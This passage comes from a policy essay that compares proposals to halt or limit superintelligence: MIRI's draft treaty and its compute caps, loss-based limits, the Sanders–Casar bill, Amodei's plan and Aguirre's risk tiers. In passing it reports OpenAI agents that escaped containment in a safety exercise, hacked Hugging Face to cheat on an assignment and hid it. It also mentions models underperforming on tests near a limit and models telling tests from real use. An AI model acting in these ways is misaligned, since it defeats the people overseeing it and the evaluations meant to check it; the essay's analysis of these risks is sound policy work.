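- two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the prohibition begins

A hobbyist or a small company could thus do permitted work without registering, but couldn't practically train a forbidden model.

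Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a hidden data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. On their assumptions, 1,000 hidden chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and 100 could do so in four months. A determined government could therefore break the limit with little risk of anyone spotting the building. But the drafters set the limit cautiously, and going far beyond it would take more chips, which are easier to find. The draft agreement also relies on sales records, informants and intelligence, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

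Inspectors would also need to know what registered chips are doing, since running an old model would be legal but training a large new one wouldn't. Article VII suggests using cameras, measuring power use, and repeating some of the declared work to see whether the results match. With the algorithms of 2025, training required chips to exchange data much faster than running a model did, so connecting chips with slow cables could prevent training while still allowing models to run. If inspectors still couldn't tell which the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

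### How the compute limit wears out

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They limit training computation instead, because a developer can calculate it in advance. As algorithms and data improve, however, a fixed limit lets developers train more capable models each year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a way to estimate how quickly this happens. It places models on a scale on which the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is 0.56, and treats a model's score as

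capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b,

where k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. The central estimates are 0.168 for k and a rise of 0.297 a year in b. Cutting a training run from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP therefore costs 0.168 × ln(100), or about 0.77, rather more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better algorithms make up 0.297 of that each year and all of it in about 2.6 years.

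The computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which leads to the same result. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in 2.6 years, which is within MIRI's limit. After about five years it would take only 10^22, and anyone with 16 H100s could train it in about a week without permission.

The estimate of k comes from only three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and the plausible range for the yearly fall is from no change to fiftyfold. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold fall, based on earlier research. The ninefold figure below comes from tracking the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models.

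| Yearly fall in the computation needed | From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | From 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| Ninefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Fiftyfold | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |

Leading models may also start from less than 10^26 FLOP. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that to train. He also said that people often overestimate how much computation Anthropic's models need. A model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP would come within MIRI's limit after 1.9 years at the sixfold rate. Regulators who relied on public estimates of training compute could also badly misjudge which models were over a limit.

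More recent evidence suggests that averages from past years may be too low. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This figure can't be added directly to the table, because more computation also lowers the loss. But a treaty body that based its limits on the trend up to 2025 might have far less time than it expected.

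### Measuring loss or ability instead

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published that data in November 2026 and proposed a different way to set limits. Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss has an advantage over computation because it falls when a company finds a better pretraining algorithm, even if the company uses no more chips. Developers can also track loss during training and stop when they reach the limit.

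In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the proposal and published the company's own loss curve. But he gave three reasons why a limit on loss isn't enough (summarised in a Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究*, 2026). First, loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later. Second, companies can change the measured loss by altering how they arrange training or format the test. Third, a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Bengio's argument against training with rewards gives some support to the third reason.

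The figures oaoage reports show that loss can be a poor measure of capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, largely because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason. A limit on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

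MIRI's limit and a loss limit would each cover some of what the other misses, because MIRI's counts the operations used in reinforcement learning and a loss limit would detect some algorithmic progress. A treaty that used both could still fail to detect a company that had found a more efficient way to do reinforcement learning. The treaty would also need a common test for loss, since each company currently measures it on its own code, and outsiders can compare only how fast the losses fall.

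Kaplan proposes combining several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He would also share data with OpenAI and other companies. These measures are much closer to what people fear about superintelligence than a count of operations is. But someone has to train a model before testing it, and testing is getting more difficult. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. A company close to a limit would also have a reason to let its model do badly on the tests.

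### Restricting research on algorithms

MIRI proposes slowing the algorithmic progress that makes a limit on computation less effective over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows why the limit alone wouldn't be enough. It estimates that the most capable models improved by about 0.55 a year on its scale, and that better algorithms alone would have supplied about 0.3 of that. If those estimates are right, freezing computation would only have roughly halved the pace of progress.

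It would also have made the limit on unregistered chips obsolete. At MIRI's threefold rate, a single H100 could do the work of 16 after two and a half years, and at the sixfold rate after about a year and a half. The technical body could keep lowering the limit, but the limit would eventually cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

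Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways to train general AI systems, if they greatly increase capability or reduce the computation required
- ways to spread training over many small sites or otherwise avoid the limits
- better methods of making AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

Governments would monitor some of this work and ban the rest. For the banned part, the prohibition would extend to funding, teaching and publishing.

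Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It would be hard to keep the restriction narrow, because a more efficient training method for a medical model may work just as well for a general one, and a researcher often can't know beforehand which kind of result an experiment will give. A ban on publication would also raise constitutional problems in the United States. Since 1946, the American government has treated nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government dropped a case that might have settled the question.

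Article IX would have officials interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, so monitoring the most important people looks feasible. Monitoring becomes much harder outside that group, since around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. A small team with a new idea and ordinary computers might never be noticed.

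These are heavy restrictions for a ban on a system that doesn't exist. The Statement's signatories could support its goal without supporting any of the restrictions, and many might not support them. But the arithmetic supports MIRI's narrower point that a limit on computation can't last for decades while research on algorithms continues freely.

### Enforcement between rivals

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months, and that a halt by just those two countries might gain a couple of years. They want every country to join, and would deny AI chips to those that don't.

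If one country suspects another of breaking the treaty, Article X would require the suspected country to grant inspectors access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the treaty encourages it to use, and on the threat of retaliation.

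Under Article XII of the draft agreement, a country with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could respond with sanctions, then cyberattacks, and as a last resort military strikes on the data centres. Other members agree not to retaliate for justified strikes. A nuclear power seems unlikely to accept the bombing of its data centres without retaliating, especially if it denied the accusation. The drafters reply that governments already act this way when they feel threatened enough, and that stating the rules in advance makes miscalculation less likely.

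A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large AI clusters and would remain open to attack if it resumed the work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They also accept that their own treaty would give governments powers they could abuse, cost industry and investors money, and end the American lead in AI. They argue that the present course carries a worse risk of abuse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of it.

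### The cost of delay

These objections all concern whether a halt would work. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the risks widely known, has since given a reason not to want a long one. He reverses MIRI's slogan in a line that Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 445*: "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies." Everyone alive will die of something, and superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

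A simplified calculation illustrates this. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose superintelligence would end those deaths but would have a 10% chance of killing everyone if companies built it now, and suppose a delay would remove that danger completely. A tenth of the people now alive would die within about 14 years. During a longer delay, more of them would die than the delay was expected to save. If the danger were 50%, a delay would be worthwhile for several decades, until half of them had died.

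The calculation rests on generous assumptions about what superintelligence could do, but it still exposes a gap in MIRI's case. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a treaty, and then ask for a halt that may last decades. If the only aim is to save the lives of people now living, MIRI's own, much more pessimistic view of the danger justifies a halt that long, but a 10% risk doesn't.

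Bostrom's more detailed models include progress in safety research, the quality of life before and after superintelligence, and how much people value extra years. In these models, going ahead is often the better choice even when the probability of catastrophe is high. If the people who are worst off get priority, the best time to go ahead is earlier still. Delay would also reduce prosperity, since people would do without whatever more capable systems could have produced.

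The main weakness of Bostrom's analysis is that he considers only people who already exist. Extinction would prevent the lives of all future generations, while a delay of a few decades would do them very little harm, so counting them makes a long halt much easier to justify. Bostrom acknowledges this limitation in a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he explains that he had planned to analyse the question from that perspective as well, and that other factors would matter in deciding which timeline is best overall. The mathematician Olle Häggström nonetheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

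In many of Bostrom's models, the best plan is to move quickly to human-level general AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. A late pause would let researchers study the actual system instead of guessing at its properties. Scher and colleagues reject this plan because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so developers might miss the right moment to pause. They also point out that once a dangerous model exists, someone could cause a catastrophe just by running it, and a ban on training would come too late. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Both warnings are reasonable, and which matters more depends largely on whether tests can detect danger in time. METR's difficulty in measuring AI research abilities favours stopping earlier.

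### Whether tools would be enough

Supporters of a halt also deny that it would mean giving up so much. In Hardin's announcement, several signatories argue that controllable tools can provide cures, clean energy and better education without superintelligence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" for this purpose.

If they are right, Bostrom's conclusion changes too. He accepts that if other methods could extend life substantially, the best time to build superintelligence might be much later, perhaps by 50 years, because fewer people would die during the wait. Those methods could include medicine developed with weaker AI, and people would only need to expect them for the calculation to change. So the two sides disagree partly about how far narrow tools and existing models could go towards treating ageing and the diseases that kill most people.

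AlphaFold and the hurricane model show that narrow systems can be extremely useful, and MIRI's draft would let developers keep improving both kinds of system. But general models are better suited to the open-ended parts of medical research, such as deciding which mechanism to investigate and making sense of a failed trial. The draft would hold those models roughly where they were when it came into force, so scientists would keep their existing assistants but miss out on better ones. Nobody has measured what share of the possible benefits would survive, so the claim that narrow tools would supply most of them is supported only by some good examples.

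## Forgoing superhuman capability by statute: the Sanders–Casar bill

Countries that joined a treaty like MIRI's would still need their own laws against building superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, have proposed one for the United States. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits, and temporarily pause work on the largest models.

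### What the bill would ban

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The second definition is close to the one in MIRI's draft. It would be illegal to build or deploy a system that meets either definition, whatever its goals, its autonomy or the amount of computation behind it.

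Sanders and Casar first described a lower threshold for superintelligence. Their summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that equalled people at 30 tasks out of 100 might count as superintelligent under the summary, but under the bill as Stan describes it, the model would have to beat people at more than 50.

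The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says the aim is to stop machines that humans cannot control. But the first definition doesn't depend on whether humans can control a system, so it would cover a sufficiently capable Scientist AI, as the Statement on Superintelligence would. Another Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, does consider autonomy. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, its definition of superintelligence refers to AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, and the bill would have the government test advanced systems before companies deploy them.

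The ban on precursors reaches much further than the ban on superintelligence. Del Schlangen, who criticised the bill in Reason magazine in November 2026, explains that a precursor characteristic is any that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the AI system's own functions.

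The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, and would count purely internal company use as deployment. The ban would therefore cover investors and anyone who has downloaded such a model, as well as the companies that train them.

### The pause, the department and the penalties

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, ten times MIRI's ceiling. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

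Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The bill would pause development, so by itself it would leave existing products on sale. But outsiders would struggle to tell which new projects it covered, because public estimates of training computation can be badly wrong.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would have a seat in the cabinet and a board of expert advisers. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, it would monitor leading systems throughout their existence and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a command to shut down. Current methods may not be able to remove such abilities, since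 the experiments on removing knowledge from language models used small models and attackers could still restore the removed knowledge.

The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and work with the State Department on agreements to ban it abroad. Until other countries agreed, their companies could keep developing it. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause for this reason.

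People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) explains as a court order to dissolve the business. These penalties would also apply to attempts. Sanders and Casar compare them to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The largest fine under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

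The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, according to Schlangen. Recklessness in American law usually means consciously disregarding a substantial risk, so a researcher could be guilty without intending to build a forbidden system.

Congress hasn't passed the bill, which is S. 5493 in the Senate. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it was unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight of AI. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar is already planning for the next Congress. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and suggested that some Republicans might support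 it.

### The bill applied to Claude Opus 5.5

Claude Opus 5.5 is a general model that Anthropic sells to the public. Whether it beats "human cognitive performance" depends first on which humans the drafters meant. It would probably beat a typical adult at most written tasks, because few adults can program, translate dozens of languages and answer questions about both tax law and kidney disease, but it probably wouldn't beat the best specialist in each of those subjects.

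The answer also depends on how someone counts the tasks. With 100 languages, there are 9,900 ways to choose one to translate from and another to translate into. If each of these pairs counted as a task, a superhuman translator could qualify as a superintelligence even if it couldn't add. Translation would barely affect the answer if it counted as one task among 100.

Ganglani thinks no model on sale meets the definition, because even the best ones fail at tasks a competent intern can handle. That isn't a good reason, because the definition doesn't require a system to beat people at everything. A system can fail at many easy tasks and still beat people at most others.

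There is no evidence that Opus 5.5 could destroy or disempower humanity. But this definition is as hard to test safely as MIRI's, so a court would have to rely on evidence about lesser abilities, such as hacking or persuasion.

The list of precursors is more of a problem for Anthropic:

- **Research on AI.** Schlangen cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The estimate covers Anthropic's models as a group, so it doesn't show how much Opus 5.5 contributed.
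- **Weapons.** Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the model as having reached the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns weapons that already exist. A prosecutor could use that document as evidence.
- **Deception.** Any model that can bluff in a game of poker has the capacity to deceive humans. If the drafters meant a tendency to deceive people who rely on it, they would need a different test.
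- **Self-modification.** A user's conversation with Claude doesn't change the model's parameters. But copies of Claude rewrote Bun, the program on which Anthropic's own coding agent runs. If the "system" includes its scaffolding, Claude has already modified part of itself.

Opus 5.5 probably isn't a superintelligence under the bill, but it very likely has at least one precursor trait, which is enough to make it illegal.

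### Whether the sponsors meant to ban existing AI

Schlangen reaches the same conclusion from the press release that accompanied the bill. In it, the sponsors wrote that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the list. He accepts that people could argue over whether a doubling of speed "greatly" accelerates research, but notes that "automate" is unqualified. He concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current systems because of what they could do, before they had harmed anyone.

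Sanders had also pointed to an incident involving existing AI. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to look for answers that would help them finish an assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. If that account is right, the agents displayed two of the listed traits, hacking and deception.

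A company's lawyers could reply that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it, whereas current models still work alongside human researchers. A press release isn't part of a statute, and American courts are supposed to resolve serious doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. But this reading would make the first trait a poor early warning, because a system that could do all AI research without people would already be superintelligent or close to it.

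The sponsors' public statements suggest another answer, that existing systems are dangerous enough to justify the law. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar said that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Some people in the industry agree. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path and supported a ban on developing superintelligence.

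These are arguments for stopping the development of stronger models, not for making it a crime to possess a model that millions of people already use. Casar's assurance about the pause doesn't protect those existing models, because a hurricane model could stay legal while every leading chatbot became illegal. If he and Sanders want to leave current products alone, they could exempt models released before a certain date, as MIRI's draft does, or describe the traits more narrowly.

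A skinny bill could drop most of the list, and with it the difficulty about deception, but it would still need to define recursive self-improvement. When the interviewer asked Casar how his ban would work, he referred to the September bill, but Schlangen found that the bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it.

### Recognising the line before training ends

A criminal law, unlike an open letter, has to be clear enough for people to know beforehand what it forbids, and American courts can strike it down if it isn't. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed a serious potential risk of injury, because judges had no reliable way to estimate that risk or decide how much was enough for the clause to apply. A court might have similar trouble with traits that "could lead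 to" superintelligence, although the bill's list of six traits makes that phrase less vague.

A developer needs the answer especially early, because building the system is itself the crime.

| What the bill restricts | When a developer can know that a system is covered |
|---|---|
| Training with 10^25 or more operations | Before training, by calculation |
| Beating humans in most domains or tasks | After testing, once someone has chosen the tasks and the humans |
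| Being able to destroy or disempower humanity | Possibly never, since no safe test could settle it |
| Having a precursor trait | Sometimes only after release, when users add tools and scaffolding |

Only the first line is easy to identify in advance, but it is in the temporary part of the bill, and better algorithms would make it less effective, as they would MIRI's ceiling.

Ganglani argues that enforcing a ban on something that doesn't exist yet depends on forecasting. He is right, even if he underrates current models. Suppose the law banned any model that beat a panel of human experts on more than 50 of 100 named tasks. A company's current model beats the panel on 40. The company expects its next model to do so on 46, and its forecasts have a standard deviation of 4 tasks. If the errors follow a bell curve, the new model has about a 16% chance of being illegal. The engineers could go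 to prison if a jury considers that a substantial risk.

The company could test the model at intervals during training and stop at 45. This would work for abilities that grow steadily, but not for one that appears between two tests or comes from software that a customer adds later. Under the sponsors' early summary, a system would also count as superintelligent if someone could "easily" modify it to become so, and a developer can't list every modification that strangers might try.

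Governments control enriched uranium as well as finished bombs. The bill's list of precursor traits is an attempt to regulate AI the same way, and the basic idea is sound, since waiting for a superintelligence to appear before enforcing the law could be fatal. But nuclear law is easier to apply, because inspectors can measure what fraction of a sample is uranium-235. The sponsors have no equivalent measurement for "automate" or "deceive". They would need to name tests and passing scores, and update them as models changed.

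The department could do some of this through its charters. It could review a company's training plan and specify when to test and when to stop, so that the company would know the limits. The company would also need to know that following the plan protected it from prosecution. Otherwise, an honest developer who discovered a forbidden trait halfway through training would have a reason not to report it.

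### Amodei's conditions

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different kind of law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Leading companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and his plan doesn't ban agency, generality or superhuman capability outright.

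Amodei and Casar are both worried about AI that speeds up the development of AI. Casar would forbid systems that can do it, whereas Amodei would allow them and slow down their use. Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic could keep selling Opus 5.5, and could use it in research if it met the conditions. Anthropic wouldn't have to predict a model's abilities perfectly before training, because evaluators would test the model and the wait would give officials time to respond.

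The plan still has to define when a model is "much stronger" and how risky training must be before the government may block it. It also relies heavily on tests, although METR has reported that measurement is getting harder. For a company, a mistake about a definition might mean a delay instead of a prison sentence, as it could under the Sanders–Casar bill, but a mistake by the evaluators could let a dangerous model through. And a company that met every condition could eventually build a superintelligence legally, which the bill would never allow.

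## Forgoing only the combination: Aguirre's "Keep the Future Human"

Anthony Aguirre reserves his strictest rules for systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (meaning capability), whereas the Sanders–Casar bill can make a system illegal for a single precursor trait. *Keep the Future Human*, which he published in March 2025, argues that the most acute risks lie where the three properties meet. Under his proposal, developers could keep building systems that lack at least one of them, such as self-driving cars, protein-folding programs, and chatbots that answer questions but don't act.

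Aguirre wrote the essay in his own name, though he runs the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence seven months later. He calls AI with all three properties AGI (artificial general intelligence), and he doesn't rule it out for ever. According to *We must not build AI to replace humans*, the home page of the essay's campaign site, such systems "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure". Until then, he would discourage them through liability and licensing, and cap computation to prevent superintelligence.

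### Why the combination is worse than its parts

Aguirre fears that AI will replace people, but a system that lacks any one of the three properties leaves them something to do. A system without autonomy still needs a person to choose the task and judge the result. In an interview for TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, Aguirre described existing systems as tools that "sit there until you ask them to do something". A system without generality may take over one task, but people keep the others. If a system's work falls short of an expert's, experts can correct it.

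A system with all three properties could do a person's whole job, including making the decisions. Aguirre compares whoever is in charge of it to a chief executive whose staff work 100 times faster. The staff would get through a year's work in less than four days, too fast for the executive to follow. Their advice would keep turning out well, and rivals who let AI decide would move faster, so the executive would end up approving everything. People could lose control this way even if the AI never disobeyed them. In *Control Inversion*, a later paper that Import AI summarises, Aguirre argues that increasingly capable AI will take power from people rather than give them more.

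This is a good reason to fear the combination more than its parts, but removing one part doesn't necessarily make a system safe. Aguirre accepts this, and compares tools to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. He expects tools to bring scams, manipulation and large job losses, and to help people who want to make chemical weapons. His answer to whether society can manage all this is "a clear…maybe". He would also put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive, so he in effect admits that counting properties misses some dangers.

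### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The 2024 version of Aguirre's essay opposed AI that was both general and superhuman, whether or not it was autonomous. The Statement on Superintelligence draws its line around the same two properties. The 2025 version added autonomy as a third, which moved a superhuman general system that only answers questions out of the most restricted group. The three properties allow eight types of system, of which the 2024 version opposed two and the 2025 version opposes one.

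The earlier version contained an argument against that exception. It listed superhuman advice among the things people hope to get from superhuman AI, and called the word "advice" disingenuous when the adviser is far more powerful than the person it advises. That person couldn't understand the basis for a recommendation, or know whether the system could have argued just as well for the opposite. A system that only answers questions could have this kind of influence. Aguirre now welcomes "smart and general passive 'oracles'", so he has to rely on other rules, chiefly the ceiling on computation, to stop them from becoming far smarter than their users.

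### The tests for "strong"

A system falls into the dangerous group if it is "strong" in every property. Aguirre gives a test for each, with examples.

| Property | Test | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Does many-step tasks or complex actions that matter in the real world without significant human oversight, or "can easily be made to" | Self-driving vehicles, robots, financial trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
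| Generality | Has a wide scope, does tasks nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving vehicles, image generators |
| Intelligence | Matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is general, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

To meet the standard for intelligence, a system only has to match experts, not surpass them. An agent that worked as well as a competent lawyer, accountant and programmer would have all three properties, even if the best people in each profession were better. The systems Aguirre considers dangerous therefore include some that are well below superintelligence.

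MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and dozens of video games without being told the rules, is a surprising example of generality. Its developers trained a separate network for each game, so the generality belongs to the learning method more than to any one trained network. By these tests, MuZero is still strong in two properties, which would bring it under fairly heavy regulation. The virology system, by contrast, has only one strong property but could help someone start a pandemic.

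Self-driving cars are hard to place too. Aguirre counts them as narrow, but he notes that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably. A manufacturer that adds such knowledge to make its cars safer also makes them more general.

### Five tiers of regulation

Aguirre sorts systems into five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4. The first four depend on how many of the properties a system is strong in, and the last depends on computation.

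| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Strong in none | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; may include a safety case approved by national authorities |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that puts the risk of major harm below a set level, and independent audits |
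| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Prior approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees the risk is below a set level, a kill switch nobody can remove, and proof of security, controllability, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
| RT-4 | Above 10^27 operations in training or 10^20 a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. For models in the two middle tiers, authorities would have to approve the safety case wherever people could use the model.

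The triple combination falls in RT-3, so a government could approve it. Aguirre would prohibit only RT-4 systems outright, until countries agreed to raise the compute ceiling. The ceiling applies to every AI model, so it would also stop a company from training even a narrow hurricane model with 10^28 operations.

RT-3 would still work as a ban for now, because nobody can provide the guarantee. Aguirre wants a guarantee to include the probability of a given event and a reason to believe that figure, as with aircraft and nuclear reactors. If the authorities accepted one major accident in 10,000 years of operation, a developer relying on testing alone would need about 30,000 years without an accident to show, with 95% confidence, that its system met the standard. A million copies of an AI system could accumulate that in 11 days, but the result would mean little unless they behaved the same way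 in tests as in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) points out that models can now often distinguish tests from real use.

Aguirre hopes mathematical proof can give assurances that testing can't. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he expects AI to make this possible for longer ones, perhaps including AI systems. The Singapore Consensus, to which more than 100 people contributed, supports research on such methods but concludes that they can't yet give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems will behave.

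The same difficulty affects RT-2, where a developer must also show that the risk is below a set level. If regulators demanded a proven figure for the risk, RT-2 could be almost as restrictive as RT-3. If they accepted the judgement of experienced auditors, they might find it hard to refuse the same evidence for a system in RT-3. The tiers differ clearly in what a developer must do before training, but how much they differ at release depends on a standard of proof that Aguirre leaves to regulators.

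### The ceilings and how to count towards them

Aguirre doesn't expect a compute ceiling to prevent AGI unless it is very low, so he proposes it as a backstop against superintelligence. His ceiling of 10^27 operations was higher than any developer had used by March 2025, but it may not prevent superintelligence for long, because the computation needed for a given ability is falling quickly.

Aguirre has also raised the limits he gave as an example in 2024. The training limit has risen from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, and the limit on use has risen from 10^16 operations a second, the output of about ten H100 chips, to 10^20, the output of about 100,000.

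The 2024 version justified the limit on use as a way to keep AI slow enough for people to stay involved. A model with a trillion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. The old limit would let such a model write up to 5,000 tokens a second, about a thousand times as fast as people read, and the new one would allow 50 million. Neither limit holds AI to a human pace, so under the 2025 version people would have to stay in charge by other means.

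How restrictive the limit is also depends on what counts as one system. Aguirre's definition includes every computation that could have changed an output, so a million separate conversations with a chatbot wouldn't be counted together, but the work of agents that exchange results would. A team of 10,000 agents, each with eight H100s to itself, could work together and stay below the limit. But he also suggests using the speed of the whole computing cluster as an approximation, which would count the separate conversations together and could put a popular chatbot over the limit.

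The same definition applies to training, so a model trained on another model's output must include the other model's computation in its total. Suppose a company trains a small model with 10^24 operations on text from a model that took 5 × 10^26. The small model's total is 5.01 × 10^26. If it also learns from a second model that took 6 × 10^26, its total rises to 1.1 × 10^27 and it becomes illegal. This prevents a company from using a huge model to train a small copy and then reporting only the computation used to train the copy. The definition also covers Drexler-style services that work together, since the computation behind every component counts towards the final output.

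Taken literally, though, the rule would count far too much computation. It traces computation back until a person has made a significant change to the material, and the web contains a lot of AI-written text that nobody has edited. If that text came from ten models that took 10^26 operations each, any new model trained on it would reach the ceiling before its developer had done any training. AI-written training code would add more. Aguirre would begin with quarterly good-faith estimates, but a workable standard would also have to ignore small contributions. He excludes trial models that a person has decided to discard, but those discarded by an AI system would presumably count.

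Companies would report any model that used more than 10^25 operations in training or 10^18 a second in use. To enforce the ceilings, Aguirre relies less on inspectors than MIRI does and more on the chips. Many phones already have security hardware that makes them useless to a thief, and AI chips could have similar features:

- A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away.
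- It could refuse to connect to chips that aren't on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.
- It could stop working unless it regularly received new permission to continue.

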